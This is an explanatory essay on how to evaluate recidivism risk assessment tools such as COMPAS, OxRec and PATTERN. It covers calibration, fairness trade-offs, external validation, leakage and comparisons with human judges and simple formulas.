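A score is calibrated if, among all the people to whom it gives a probability *q*, a share *q* go on to have the outcome:

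$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{p} = q) = q$$

*Selecting a risk assessment tool to use in practice* (Fazel and Wolf, 2018) gives the example of a tool that predicts a 20% chance of self-harm in its high-risk group when only 10% of the group harm themselves. Here is a fuller invented case, with 100 people at each risk level.

| Predicted risk | Expected reoffenders | Actual reoffenders |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 10 |
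| 40% | 40 | 20 |
| 60% | 60 | 30 |
| Total | 120 | 60 |

The expected-to-observed ratio, or E/O, is the sum of the predicted probabilities divided by the number of people who had the outcome:

$$\frac{E}{O} = \frac{\sum_i \hat{p}_i}{\sum_i y_i}$$

Here *y* is 1 for a reoffender and 0 for anyone else. The ratio in the table is 120 ÷ 60 = 2, so the instrument predicts twice as much reoffending as occurs. If the developer halves every prediction, the ratio becomes a perfect 1, but the AUC stays at 0.64 because halving doesn't change the order in which people are ranked.

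Halving every score can also put people in the wrong risk band. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues imagine scores that perfectly separate reoffenders from everyone else and give each person's correct risk. If every score is halved but the cut-offs stay the same, some medium-risk people move into the low band and high-risk people into the medium band, while the AUC stays at 1.

An E/O of 1 isn't enough either. A developer who gave all 300 people in the table a risk of 20% would correctly predict a total of 60 reoffenders without distinguishing higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. An instrument that overstated the risk for young people and understated it for older people by the same total would also have an E/O of 1.

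The Brier score reflects both how well predictions rank people and how closely they match observed rates. It is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, so lower is better. The original predictions in the table score 0.20 and the halved ones 0.15. Giving everyone the base rate of 20% scores 0.16, which is better than the original predictions taken at face value, even though the instrument ranked people fairly well.

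Errors of this size occur in practice. Only two of the 36 validation studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed reported calibration, both for Static-99, an instrument for predicting sexual reoffending. In the larger study, of 17,455 men, the E/O was 1.90, so the instrument predicted nearly twice as many reoffenders as there were. In the smaller study, it was 1.30, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.96, so the instrument could have predicted too few reoffenders or too many.

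This check isn't possible for a COMPAS score on its own, because a rank gives no probability to compare with the outcomes.

### The ProPublica dispute

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which of these measures should be equal across racial groups. ProPublica followed 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, for two years and treated a medium or high score as a flag. These are its results for black and white defendants.

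| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates in the last two rows. Northpointe emphasised the PPV, which showed that flagged defendants had roughly the same risk of reoffending whatever their race. Other researchers defended COMPAS on the grounds that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Chouldechova calls this property calibration, although it requires only that the groups' rates match each other, not that they match the predictions.

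Chouldechova showed that both sides could be right about the numbers, because the measures are linked by an identity:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The identity follows from counting. For example, a tool might have a PPV and a sensitivity of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

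| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 240 |
| Total flagged, if 60% of flags are right | 500 | 400 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 160 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 27% |

The instrument doesn't use group membership, and 60% of flags are correct in both groups. Group 1 has more reoffenders, and therefore more correct flags. To keep the share of correct flags at 60%, it must also have more wrong ones. These fall on a smaller number of non-reoffenders, so Group 1's false positive rate is higher. When base rates differ, an imperfect instrument with equal PPVs can't also have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

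The gap in false positive rates was wider in Broward County than in this example because COMPAS also flagged 72% of black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones. If it had flagged 72% of white reoffenders with the same PPV, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been 32%. Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained at a higher cut-off than ProPublica's, which some critics had called too low because it counted medium scores as flags.

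The identity makes unequal error rates weaker evidence that the formula is biased, but the errors can still do harm. If a court added 12 months to the sentence of everyone flagged, the Broward rates imply that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants. Chouldechova treats whether that result is fair as a social and ethical question, which no statistical property of the score can settle.

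*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a processing error inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated within one outcome group. If those rates stay the same, correcting the base rate lowers the overall PPV from 61% to about 52%. The data also cover arrests rather than crimes, so the difference in base rates may partly reflect policing. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015.

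A developer who accepts the base rates cannot make the PPV, false positive rate and sensitivity all equal across groups. Chouldechova estimates that keeping the PPVs equal while lowering the black false positive rate to the white rate would mean missing about 70% of black reoffenders instead of 28%. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the PPVs differ, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group. In the invented example, a false positive rate of 30% and a sensitivity of 60% in both groups would give PPVs of 67% for Group 1 and 57% for Group 2. A judge would then have to remember that the same label meant a higher risk for a defendant from Group 1 than for one from Group 2.

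## Looking for independent tests of the instrument

A court learns little from an AUC of 0.71 if the developers calculated it from the same records they used to set the points. External validation means testing the finished formula on people whose records the developers didn't use to build it. In an independent validation, the developers also take no part in the test, but they did take part in many of the published external tests.

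### Tests of sentencing instruments

Fazel and colleagues searched for tests of 11 instruments that courts commonly consult at sentencing. They included studies published up to February 2021 that followed adults and recorded new offences in the community, rather than misconduct in prisons or hospitals. They found 36 studies, covering 597,665 people. In 27 of the studies, no author had developed the instrument, but those studies covered only 177,711 people, about 30% of the total. Two studies of OASys, the Offender Assessment System of England and Wales, covered almost half of all the people.

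Only six of the 11 instruments had an independent test on more than 500 people.

| Instrument | Large independent studies | Median AUC | Pooled AUC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSI-R | 6 | 0.65 | 0.64 (0.60–0.68) |
| Static-99 (sexual reoffending) | 4 | 0.66 | 0.66 (0.60–0.73) |
| PCL-R (a psychopathy checklist) | 2 | 0.62 | 0.62 (0.53–0.70) |
| PCRA (US federal probation) | 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 (0.73–0.74) |
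| COMPAS | 1 | – | – |
| LS/CMI (a later version of the LSI-R) | 1 | – | – |

Independent tests of the HCR-20, a guide to judging the risk of violence, included only 307 and 83 people. Every study of OASys and of Ohio's system had a developer among its authors. The review found no eligible study of Indiana's system or of the Nonviolent Risk Assessment.

The individual AUCs in the 16 large independent studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75, so all were better than chance, though some only slightly. The PCRA appears to perform best, but that result rests on only two studies, and other research has found it poorly calibrated for women and for the youngest and oldest age groups. Some evidence does favour the tools, since most AUCs were 0.70 or higher in studies that collected their data before sentencing, which is when a judge would use the score.

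Only two of the 36 studies, both of Static-99, checked calibration. Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 large independent studies as having a high risk of bias. Ten of the 16 could have missed offences by people who had moved away. Eight had problems in the analysis, such as leaving out some participants, ignoring differences in how long people were followed, or having fewer than 100 reoffenders. The rating scale comes from medicine and is strict, since a single bad answer can be enough for a "high" rating. Fazel and colleagues accept that it may be too severe for studies of crime. A high rating is a reason to read a study closely, but it doesn't show that the AUC is too high.

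### Small studies and developers' studies

Small studies and developers' studies typically reported higher AUCs. Five of the 12 highest AUCs came from studies of Static-99 with fewer than 500 people, and the highest AUC for Static-99 came from a small study in which its developers took part.

Small samples alone don't explain this, because chance should produce as many low figures as high ones. Suppose an instrument's true AUC is 0.65 and 20% of people reoffend. By the usual formula, 95% of studies with 200 people would find an AUC between 0.55 and 0.75, and 95% of those with 2,000 would find one between 0.62 and 0.68. If only the half of the small studies with the higher AUCs were published, their average would be about 0.69. Selective publication could therefore produce the pattern, although a statistical test across all the studies found no clear evidence of it.

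The higher figures in developers' studies have at least two possible explanations. Developers have a stake in the result and make many small choices in the analysis that could raise the figure. They may also run the instrument better than a busy probation office does, with well-trained raters and complete files. Either way, an agency that buys the instrument should expect a lower figure than the developer advertises.

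Independent tests are scarce partly because of how the research is funded. According to Fazel and colleagues, government agencies have paid for most of it, and many commission the developers to evaluate their own tools. A decent test also needs a large sample. The usual advice is to include at least 100 people who reoffend, which means a sample of 500 if 20% do.

### Agreement between raters

Fazel and colleagues also collected figures on reliability in the strict sense. Most studies that measured it used the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the people scored:

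$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people} + \text{variance from raters and error}}$$

Most values were between 0.70 and 0.90, and the lowest was 0.68, for the LS/CMI. These figures are respectable and don't support a general complaint that two assessors will give the same person very different scores.

Raters can still disagree about a person whose score is near a cut-off. Suppose LSI-R scores have a standard deviation of 8 points and an ICC of 0.80. The typical error in one rater's score is then 8 × √(1 − 0.80), or about 3.6 points. If a man's average score over many raters would be 26, about a quarter of them would give him 29 or more, which both Colorado agencies class as high risk.

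The evidence is also thin. The review found only one relevant estimate each for COMPAS, the LS/CMI and the HCR-20, and none for OASys or the PCRA.

### Similar figures under different names

Reviews of other settings report similar numbers but don't always describe them the same way. Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial instruments and called their predictive validity typically "good to excellent". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the AUCs as 0.64 to 0.73. That range falls within the 0.57 to 0.75 reported in the sentencing review by Fazel and colleagues, who called the evidence "poor to moderate".

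Much of the contrast comes from the lack of an agreed benchmark. The US Justice Department's research arm counts an AUC of 0.639 as moderate and 0.714 as strong, while Fazel and colleagues refused to use such thresholds. They also judged the evidence weaker because calibration and error rates were missing. The numbers in two reviews are therefore a better basis for comparison than labels such as "moderate" or "strong". Prins and Reich (2021), in *Criminogenic risk assessment*, examined 39 earlier reviews and meta-analyses partly to see whether researchers' conclusions matched their own evidence.

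Similar studies have been done on psychiatric patients, with smaller samples. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) covers 50 studies of patients discharged from secure hospitals. The studies tested 36 tools on 10,460 people, an average of 209 per study. Pooled AUCs for violent reoffending, from independent tests with at least 100 patients, ranged from 0.64 for Static-99 to 0.72 for the H10, the ten items of the HCR-20 about a patient's history. The full HCR-20 had an AUC of 0.69, so its other ten items did not visibly improve prediction, although the margins of error overlap.

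All but one of the 50 studies were rated at high risk of bias, largely because only one had assessed calibration. Women made up 12% of the participants, and the two studies that included only women had 71 and 45 participants.

### Why published figures shrink on new cases

One cause is overfitting, in which a formula fits chance patterns in the data used to build it. Fazel and Wolf imagine a developer with hundreds of recorded facts who discovers that everyone born on a Friday went on to offend. Adding Friday births to the formula would improve its results only on those records. Such chance patterns are common when a developer tries many variables. If 100 facts have no connection with crime, about five of them will still pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance. Fazel and Wolf cite a rule of thumb that a sample should contain at least ten people with the outcome for each variable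 tested, so testing 20 variables requires at least 200 reoffenders.

Developers can overfit the outcome too. A team might try follow-up periods of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, find that the tool performs best at 6, and present 6 months as the period they had intended to use from the start. Fazel and Wolf compare this to watching your horse lose and then claiming you had bet on the next race.

A second cause is leakage, which occurs when the inputs contain information that won't be available when someone uses the tool. Suppose a developer downloads a court database in 2026 to predict whether defendants from 2022 were arrested again within two years, and uses each person's number of arrests as an input. Two men each had two arrests on record in 2022. One was arrested again in 2023, so the database now lists three arrests for him and two for the other man. The formula will learn to "predict" new arrests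 from a count that already includes them. Setting aside half of the records for testing won't expose the mistake, because that half has the same fault. A court using the formula on a new defendant will have only the earlier arrests, so the predictions will be less accurate than they were in testing.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of this problem from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also corrected the errors in several studies where complex models had seemed to predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, and the advantage disappeared.

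The drop can be large, as a somewhat dated hospital example shows. Epic, which sells hospital record systems, offered a model to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the alert level examined, the model raised an alarm for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

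One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. This is close to leakage, since a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, and an alarm at that point comes late. Epic revised the model in 2022. The medical news outlet STAT reported that the new version relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, and that Epic now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The Michigan figures describe the old version, but they are still a good argument for outside testing, since hundreds of hospitals had the model before anyone published a large independent test.

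Performance figures also fall when a tool is used on people or outcomes unlike those it was developed on. Fazel and Wolf give the example of a tool tested only on men, which will overstate the risk for women unless it adjusts for sex. They offer a related explanation for the poor record of suicide risk scales. Several common ones, such as SAD PERSONS, began as symptom checklists and were not designed to predict suicide.

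Machine learning has not solved that problem. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies. The algorithms missed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide, rating them as low risk. Only about 6% of the people rated high risk went on to die by suicide, partly because suicide is rare.

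### A Swedish tool in England

OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, is a more encouraging case. It uses 14 facts about a person's background, criminal record and mental health to estimate the chance of a violent offence after prison. Its developers fitted it to Swedish registers, and a test on other Swedish data gave an AUC of 0.76. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues then applied it to 1,770 people released into the Thames Valley police area in 2017 and 2018 (*Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, 2023).

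The AUC was 0.71, a modest fall given how much had changed. The English files lacked data on education, income and severe mental disorder, so the researchers gave everyone the Swedish average on those items. For drug, alcohol and other mental health problems, they had police warning markers instead of diagnoses.

However, the actual risk was two to three times the probability the tool predicted. Within two years, 43% of the English group had a recorded violent offence, compared with 21% in Sweden. The main reason was that the English data counted people whom police suspected of a violent offence, while the Swedish data counted only convictions.

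The researchers corrected this by recalibrating the tool. OxRec is a survival model, which calculates risk from two parts:

$$\text{risk by time } t = 1 - S_0(t)^{\exp(\text{score})}$$

*S*₀(*t*) is the share of people with a score of zero who have not reoffended by time *t*, and exp(score) is a person's rate of reoffending divided by the rate for someone with a score of zero. To see how resetting *S*₀ works, suppose a person with a score of zero has the average two-year risk for their country.

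| Rate of offending compared with a score of zero | Risk with the Swedish baseline | Risk with the English baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 11% | 25% |
| Equal | 21% | 43% |
| Double | 38% | 68% |

Everyone's risk rises, but the AUC stays the same. Beaudry and colleagues also rescaled the scores, but did not need to change the relative weights of the items.

After the update, calibration was good, though predictions were slightly too high for the lowest-risk groups and slightly too low for the highest-risk ones. This is weaker evidence than the AUC because the researchers had adjusted the tool to fit these same 1,770 people, so the average prediction was bound to match the observed rate. Even after this adjustment, only 56% of the people flagged at a 40% cut-off reoffended violently within two years.

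The study was also not independent, because two of its authors, Seena Fazel and Thomas Fanshawe, helped to develop OxRec. It would have counted as a developers' study under the rule that Fazel and colleagues applied in their own review. *External validation of a risk assessment tool (OxRec) of violent reoffending* (Dickson, Short and colleagues, 2026) describes another English validation, which also tests whether facts such as school exclusion improve the predictions. Fazel is a co-author of that paper too.

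### Governments checking their own tools

American law requires the Justice Department to revalidate PATTERN, the federal prison tool, every year. The fourth revalidation, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. The AUCs were 0.745 to 0.776 for each person's last assessment before release, and 0.709 to 0.748 for the first. The National Institute of Corrections' *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) gives 0.75 to 0.79 for earlier groups, so PATTERN's AUCs have hardly fallen. By this measure it does better than nearly every tool in the sentencing review.

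The error rates look less impressive. Of the people whom the violence scale rated medium or high risk, 32% of the men and 18% of the women were arrested for violence within three years. The scale also missed 76% of the women who were arrested for violence. PATTERN's general reoffending scales overpredicted the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people.

These checks are only partly independent, because the two outside consultants who did the work, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, were under contract to the department that owns the tool. With a third author they also wrote *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (2023), which the department's library describes as the first external validation of PATTERN. The checks were still useful. The first annual review examined the original data and code and found mistakes in how the developers had scored and coded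 some items, and the department had to rebuild the tool.

The revalidation also tested a slightly different procedure from the one in use. The researchers calculated scores afterwards from prison records and, unlike prison staff, did not count people waiting for a place on a high-school-equivalency course as enrolled. Revalidation is required every year, but the latest PATTERN revalidation listed on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page dates from August 2024.

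Risk assessment tools in England and Wales get less outside scrutiny. Fazel and Wolf found no independent validation of OASys in 2018, and neither did the later review. The Ministry of Justice designs the statistical tools that the prison and probation service uses, and the ministry's own *Revalidation* (2024) rechecked all of them. Philip Howard, the first author of both OASys studies in the sentencing review, leads the ministry's data science on risk assessment. The Forensic Psychology Podcast (2024) introduced him as an author or co-author of every such tool in use.

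A developer's own check can still find problems. The Ministry of Justice found that its predictor of sexual reoffending had become less accurate, though it judged the performance still acceptable. A companion paper, *The Actuarial Prediction of Sexual Reoffending*, identified changing patterns of offending as a possible cause and proposed replacement scores. One of them covers indecent images together with offences against children that involve no direct contact. A tool that once predicted well may no longer be valid after the crimes it predicts have changed.

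### Ten questions to ask

Fazel and Wolf propose ten questions for anyone choosing a tool, the first five on external validation and the other five on development. They advise against routine use of a tool that fails the first question, except in unusual circumstances. They mention a parole tool in Georgia that sorted people into low, medium and high risk without any published data on its accuracy or on what the three labels meant.

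None of the ten questions covers who carried out the validation, or whether every input would be available when the decision is made. Both are worth adding, since the first helps to catch developer bias and the second catches leakage. The last column below applies the questions to OxRec in England. OxRec does well, which is unsurprising because Fazel helped to write both the tool and the questions.

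| Question | What to look for | OxRec in England |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Has anyone tested the tool on new people? | A separate sample; a random half of the developer's data doesn't count | Yes, though developers took part |
| 2. Were those people and outcomes like yours? | Similar people, base rate and definition of the outcome | Partly; England counted suspicions as well as convictions |
| 3. Was the test sound? | A plan written beforehand, an unchanged formula, at least 100 people with the outcome | Largely; 550 people reoffended in the first year, but three items were missing |
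| 4. Does it report the essential figures? | Error rates at stated cut-offs, and calibration | Yes |
| 5. Is the tool useful and practical? | Clear risk levels and factual items that different raters will score alike | Yes; it gives probabilities, and staff can fill it in from records |
| 6. Did the developers follow a plan? | Sample, variables, outcome and analysis fixed in advance | Yes |
| 7. How did they choose the variables? | At least ten people with the outcome for each variable tested | From earlier research, then by statistical tests |
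| 8. How did they weight them? | Weights that reflect how strongly each item predicts the outcome | By the size of each item's effect |
| 9. How did they choose the other settings? | Follow-up periods and cut-offs fixed before anyone saw the results | They fixed the risk levels in advance |
| 10. Did they test it internally first? | Repeated tests on random samples drawn from the original data | Yes |

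## Comparing the instrument with people and simple rules

A risk instrument can pass all of these checks and still predict no better than the judge it is meant to help, or than a very simple rule. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that COMPAS was not clearly better at predicting recidivism than untrained people or a formula that uses two facts about the defendant.

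### Untrained people and a two-item formula

Dressel and Farid wrote short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from ProPublica's Broward County data, giving each person's sex, age, current charge and past offences. They recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read 50 descriptions and guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, learning after each guess whether it was right. Participants averaged 62% accuracy, against 65% for COMPAS. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have scored 52%.

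Twenty people read each description, so the researchers could also pool the answers. Dartmouth College's announcement of the study, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), gives an accuracy of 67% for the pooled answers and 65.2% for COMPAS. The crowd and COMPAS agreed on about 69.2% of the defendants and disagreed on the other 308. When two yes-or-no predictions disagree, exactly one is right, so the crowd was right about roughly 163 of the 308 and COMPAS about 145, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

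Pooling people's predictions helped surprisingly little. If 20 people each had a 62% chance of being right about any defendant, and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right about 86% of the time. The crowd was right only 67% of the time, so people must have tended to make the same mistakes about the same defendants. This would happen if those defendants' descriptions were misleading. For example, nearly everyone will be wrong about a 19-year-old with four past offences who is never arrested again.

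The two-item formula used age and the number of past convictions. It was a logistic regression, the method described at the start for setting an instrument's points. An invented version might be

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1 - 0.05 \times \text{age} + 0.15 \times \text{past convictions}$$

This formula predicts reoffending when *p* is above 50%, which happens when the right side is positive. It predicts that a 21-year-old will reoffend if they have at least one past conviction, and a 40-year-old if they have at least seven. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that Dressel and Farid's formula was 66.6% accurate when it used all seven facts from the descriptions, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS, and that the version using only two did about as well as COMPAS.

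These results are bad for COMPAS, but they don't show that formulas are useless, because the two-item rule is also a formula. Dressel nevertheless said that the use of all such instruments in courtrooms should be questioned. The results give courts a reason to ask what a long questionnaire adds.

The comparison also gave the short formula an advantage, because the researchers fitted it to Broward County records, while COMPAS is used in many states. The often-repeated contrast between the formula's two items and COMPAS's 137 is somewhat unfair. The documented formula for this COMPAS score is a short sum, so many of the 137 answers probably have little or no effect on it.

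### Taking away the feedback

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 participants and randomly chose who would get immediate feedback, which most judges don't get. They asked for a probability rather than a yes or no, and paid a bonus for good forecasts. They also tested predictions of violent arrests in Broward County and predictions based on LSI-R records from two other states.

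Here are the accuracy figures for the two Broward County tasks. For participants who received feedback, the researchers counted only the last ten of their 50 answers, to allow for learning.

| | Any new arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 48% | 11% |
| Participants with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| Participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| The researchers' logistic regression | 68% | 89% |
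| Predicting that nobody will be arrested | 52% | 89% |

The first column reproduces Dressel and Farid's result: people did nearly as well as COMPAS, even without feedback. In the second column, COMPAS scored 89%, 29 points higher than people without feedback. But a rule that flags nobody also scores 89%, so COMPAS's score is no evidence that it can pick out violent people.

The 60% score does show that participants predicted violence far too often. Someone who flags 60% of the people later arrested for violence, and 40% of everyone else, would score exactly 60%. Lin and colleagues had told participants the base rate repeatedly, but only those who also saw outcomes became noticeably less likely to predict an arrest. Judges rarely get such feedback. The researchers suggest that courts could record judges' estimates and later tell them what happened, though they expect this to correct overprediction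 more easily than poor ranking of people by risk.

Better evidence for the formulas comes from the LSI-R records, where the researchers could vary how much participants knew. Some participants saw only a defendant's age, sex and past arrests, while others saw age, sex and a sentence on each of ten LSI-R topics, such as work, drinking and criminal history. People given the short descriptions ranked defendants about as well as a regression given the same facts. The longer descriptions improved the regression's rankings but hardly improved people's.

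Suppose a probation service has programme places for half of the people it supervises and wants to give them to those most likely to reoffend. Choosing at random would reach 50 of every 100 reoffenders. In the data from a southwestern state, where 9% of people returned to custody, participants given the longer descriptions and no feedback would have reached 58, the LSI-R 74 and the regression 80. In a midwestern state, the figures were 57, 62 and 66. The midwestern data cover only 311 people, about 90 of whom were arrested again, so the difference there between the participants and the LSI-R is four or five reoffenders.

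Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested these findings, but the two experiments are mostly compatible. Dressel and Farid showed that people can match COMPAS when someone has already picked out a few useful facts for them. Lin and colleagues showed that people need that help more than formulas do. This fits older research on clinical and statistical prediction, including a meta-analysis Lin and colleagues cite of 41 studies, in which formulas reliably outperformed human judgement.

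Neither experiment tested judges. Judges have training and can see the defendant, but they must also sort through a lot of distracting material. Even the longer descriptions in the experiments contained only facts relevant to reoffending, while a real file may include a victim's statement or a lawyer's argument. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore regard the human forecasts in these experiments as artificially good.

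### Real judges

Studies suggest that judges often use short rules too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment on bail in which a rule using only two factors best matched the decisions of 75.5% of participants. The choice may sometimes be between a short rule that anyone can inspect and one that a judge follows without realising it.

The best-known comparison with actual decisions is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a machine learning model on past bail cases. The model consists of many small decision trees, built in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The researchers then simulated releasing the people it rated the lowest risk. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mainly means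 failure to appear in court.

The same ranking can offer either benefit. Suppose a formula sorts 1,000 defendants into three groups, and a judge who relies on other impressions detains 200 of them.

| Group | People | Chance of missing court | Judge detains | Judge releases | Released people who miss court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 500 | 5% | 60 | 440 | 22 |
| Medium risk | 300 | 20% | 60 | 240 | 48 |
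| High risk | 200 | 50% | 80 | 120 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 200 | 800 | 130 |

If the court instead detains all 200 high-risk people and releases everyone else, 25 low-risk and 60 medium-risk defendants miss court. That is 85 instead of 130, a fall of 35%. If the court also releases 90 of the high-risk people, another 45 miss court, which brings the total back to 130, but the court detains only 110 people instead of 200.

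This calculation assumes that the people the judge detained were no riskier than the released people in the same group. Suppose the judge had detained some defendants because of threats to flee that weren't in the file, and that the true risk was 40% for the 60 detained low-risk people and 45% for the 60 detained medium-risk people. Following the formula would then lead to 121 missed court dates, an improvement of 7% rather than 35%.

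Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this selective labels problem by comparing lenient and strict judges and trying several assumptions about people whom even lenient judges detained. They also chose to study bail because the law told these judges to consider only the risk of flight or a new arrest. At sentencing, by contrast, a judge who imprisons a low-risk person may be punishing a serious crime rather than making a bad forecast. The study's figures are for a court in which everyone follows the model, so they are an upper estimate of what advice could achieve.

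The study's account of how judges go wrong may be more useful than its headline percentages. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Strict judges detained additional people from every risk level, rather than just the next riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, treating low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious and releasing high-risk people if it was minor.

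Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to imitate the judges, and following it would have led to less crime than the judges' own decisions did. Such a model is no better than the judges at identifying which facts matter. Its advantage is probably consistency, since it treats the same file the same way every time.

Later work on the same data supports a more cautious conclusion. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan (2024) made fewer assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing the decisions where those mistakes occurred with algorithmic ones was an improvement, but whether replacing every decision was also an improvement depended on how one weighed jail against misconduct.

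### An instrument that did worse

None of this shows that the instruments courts already use are better than judges. Kleinberg and colleagues tested a model they had built for the purpose. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* uses data from the Wisconsin trial to compare the PSA's recommendations with the decisions of judges acting alone. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, the PSA's recommendations had higher overall error and false positive rates for new offences than the judges' decisions, and called for cash bail more often than necessary.

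The recommendation depends on the court system's own chart as well as the score, so this result alone does not show that the score is poor. If the chart sets the threshold for cash bail at 3 out of 6 when 5 would have been enough, the recommendations will produce many false positives even if the score ranks people well. A court should try changing such a chart before it gives up on the score. Still, the recommendation is what the judge receives, and in this trial it was worse than the judge's own decision.

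Some judges also know things that the formula leaves out. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that when bail judges overrode an algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe what may set the other judges apart. Those judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The less successful judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address didn't predict misconduct particularly well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied only 62 judges, so very few beat the algorithm.

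### Better methods and bigger files

More powerful methods have generally not done better than the short formulas. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice* (Travaini, Pacchioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 12 studies that used machine learning to predict reoffending, and found that logistic regression performed about as well as more complex methods. These results are some of the best from individual studies.

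| Data | People | Outcome | Best method | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota prison releases | 27,772 | Any reoffending | A variant of logistic regression | 0.78 |
| Finnish prison assessments and criminal records | 746 | General and violent reoffending | Random forest | 0.78 |
| Catalan prison assessments | 2,634 | Violent reoffending | Neural network | 0.78 |
| Florida youth records | 3,061 | Sexual reoffending | Random forest | 0.71 |
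| Catalan youth assessments and records | 853 | Violent reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.71 |
| Texas tests of thinking and self-control | 730 | Any reoffending | A variant of logistic regression | 0.70 |

The outcomes differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. Still, the figures all fall between 0.70 and 0.78, which is striking given how much the methods and kinds of information differ. The Texas researchers, who gave people on probation a set of psychological tests, including one on reading emotions from photographs of eyes, got the lowest figure. Most of the figures would probably be lower on new cases, because each row gives the method that did best in its study.

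Travaini and colleagues also report 96% accuracy for predicting sexual reoffending in the Netherlands, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.77. Sexual reoffending is rare, so a rule that flagged nobody would probably have been about as accurate.

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) made a more direct comparison using records from Florida and Kentucky. The study predicted six kinds of offence over six months and over two years, making 12 tasks. Complex models that nobody can read were not significantly better than simple ones on any task. Some of the simple models fit on one page as a table of points, and they generally did better than COMPAS and the PSA. Arnold Ventures, the successor to the foundation that built the PSA, partly funded the study, so bias in favour of the funder is unlikely to explain the result.

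Models built on data from one state tended to predict less accurately in the other. This may largely explain why the simple models outperformed COMPAS and the PSA, which the researchers had not fitted to local data. An agency that wants better predictions may therefore gain more from refitting a short formula to its own recent cases than from buying a more complex tool.

A much larger test outside criminal justice had a similar result. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes for American children and their families when the children were 15, including school grades and eviction. The teams had thousands of survey answers collected between the child's birth and age nine. The best entries explained only about a fifth of the variation in grades and about 5% in eviction. They were only slightly better than a simple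 regression using four facts chosen by a researcher.

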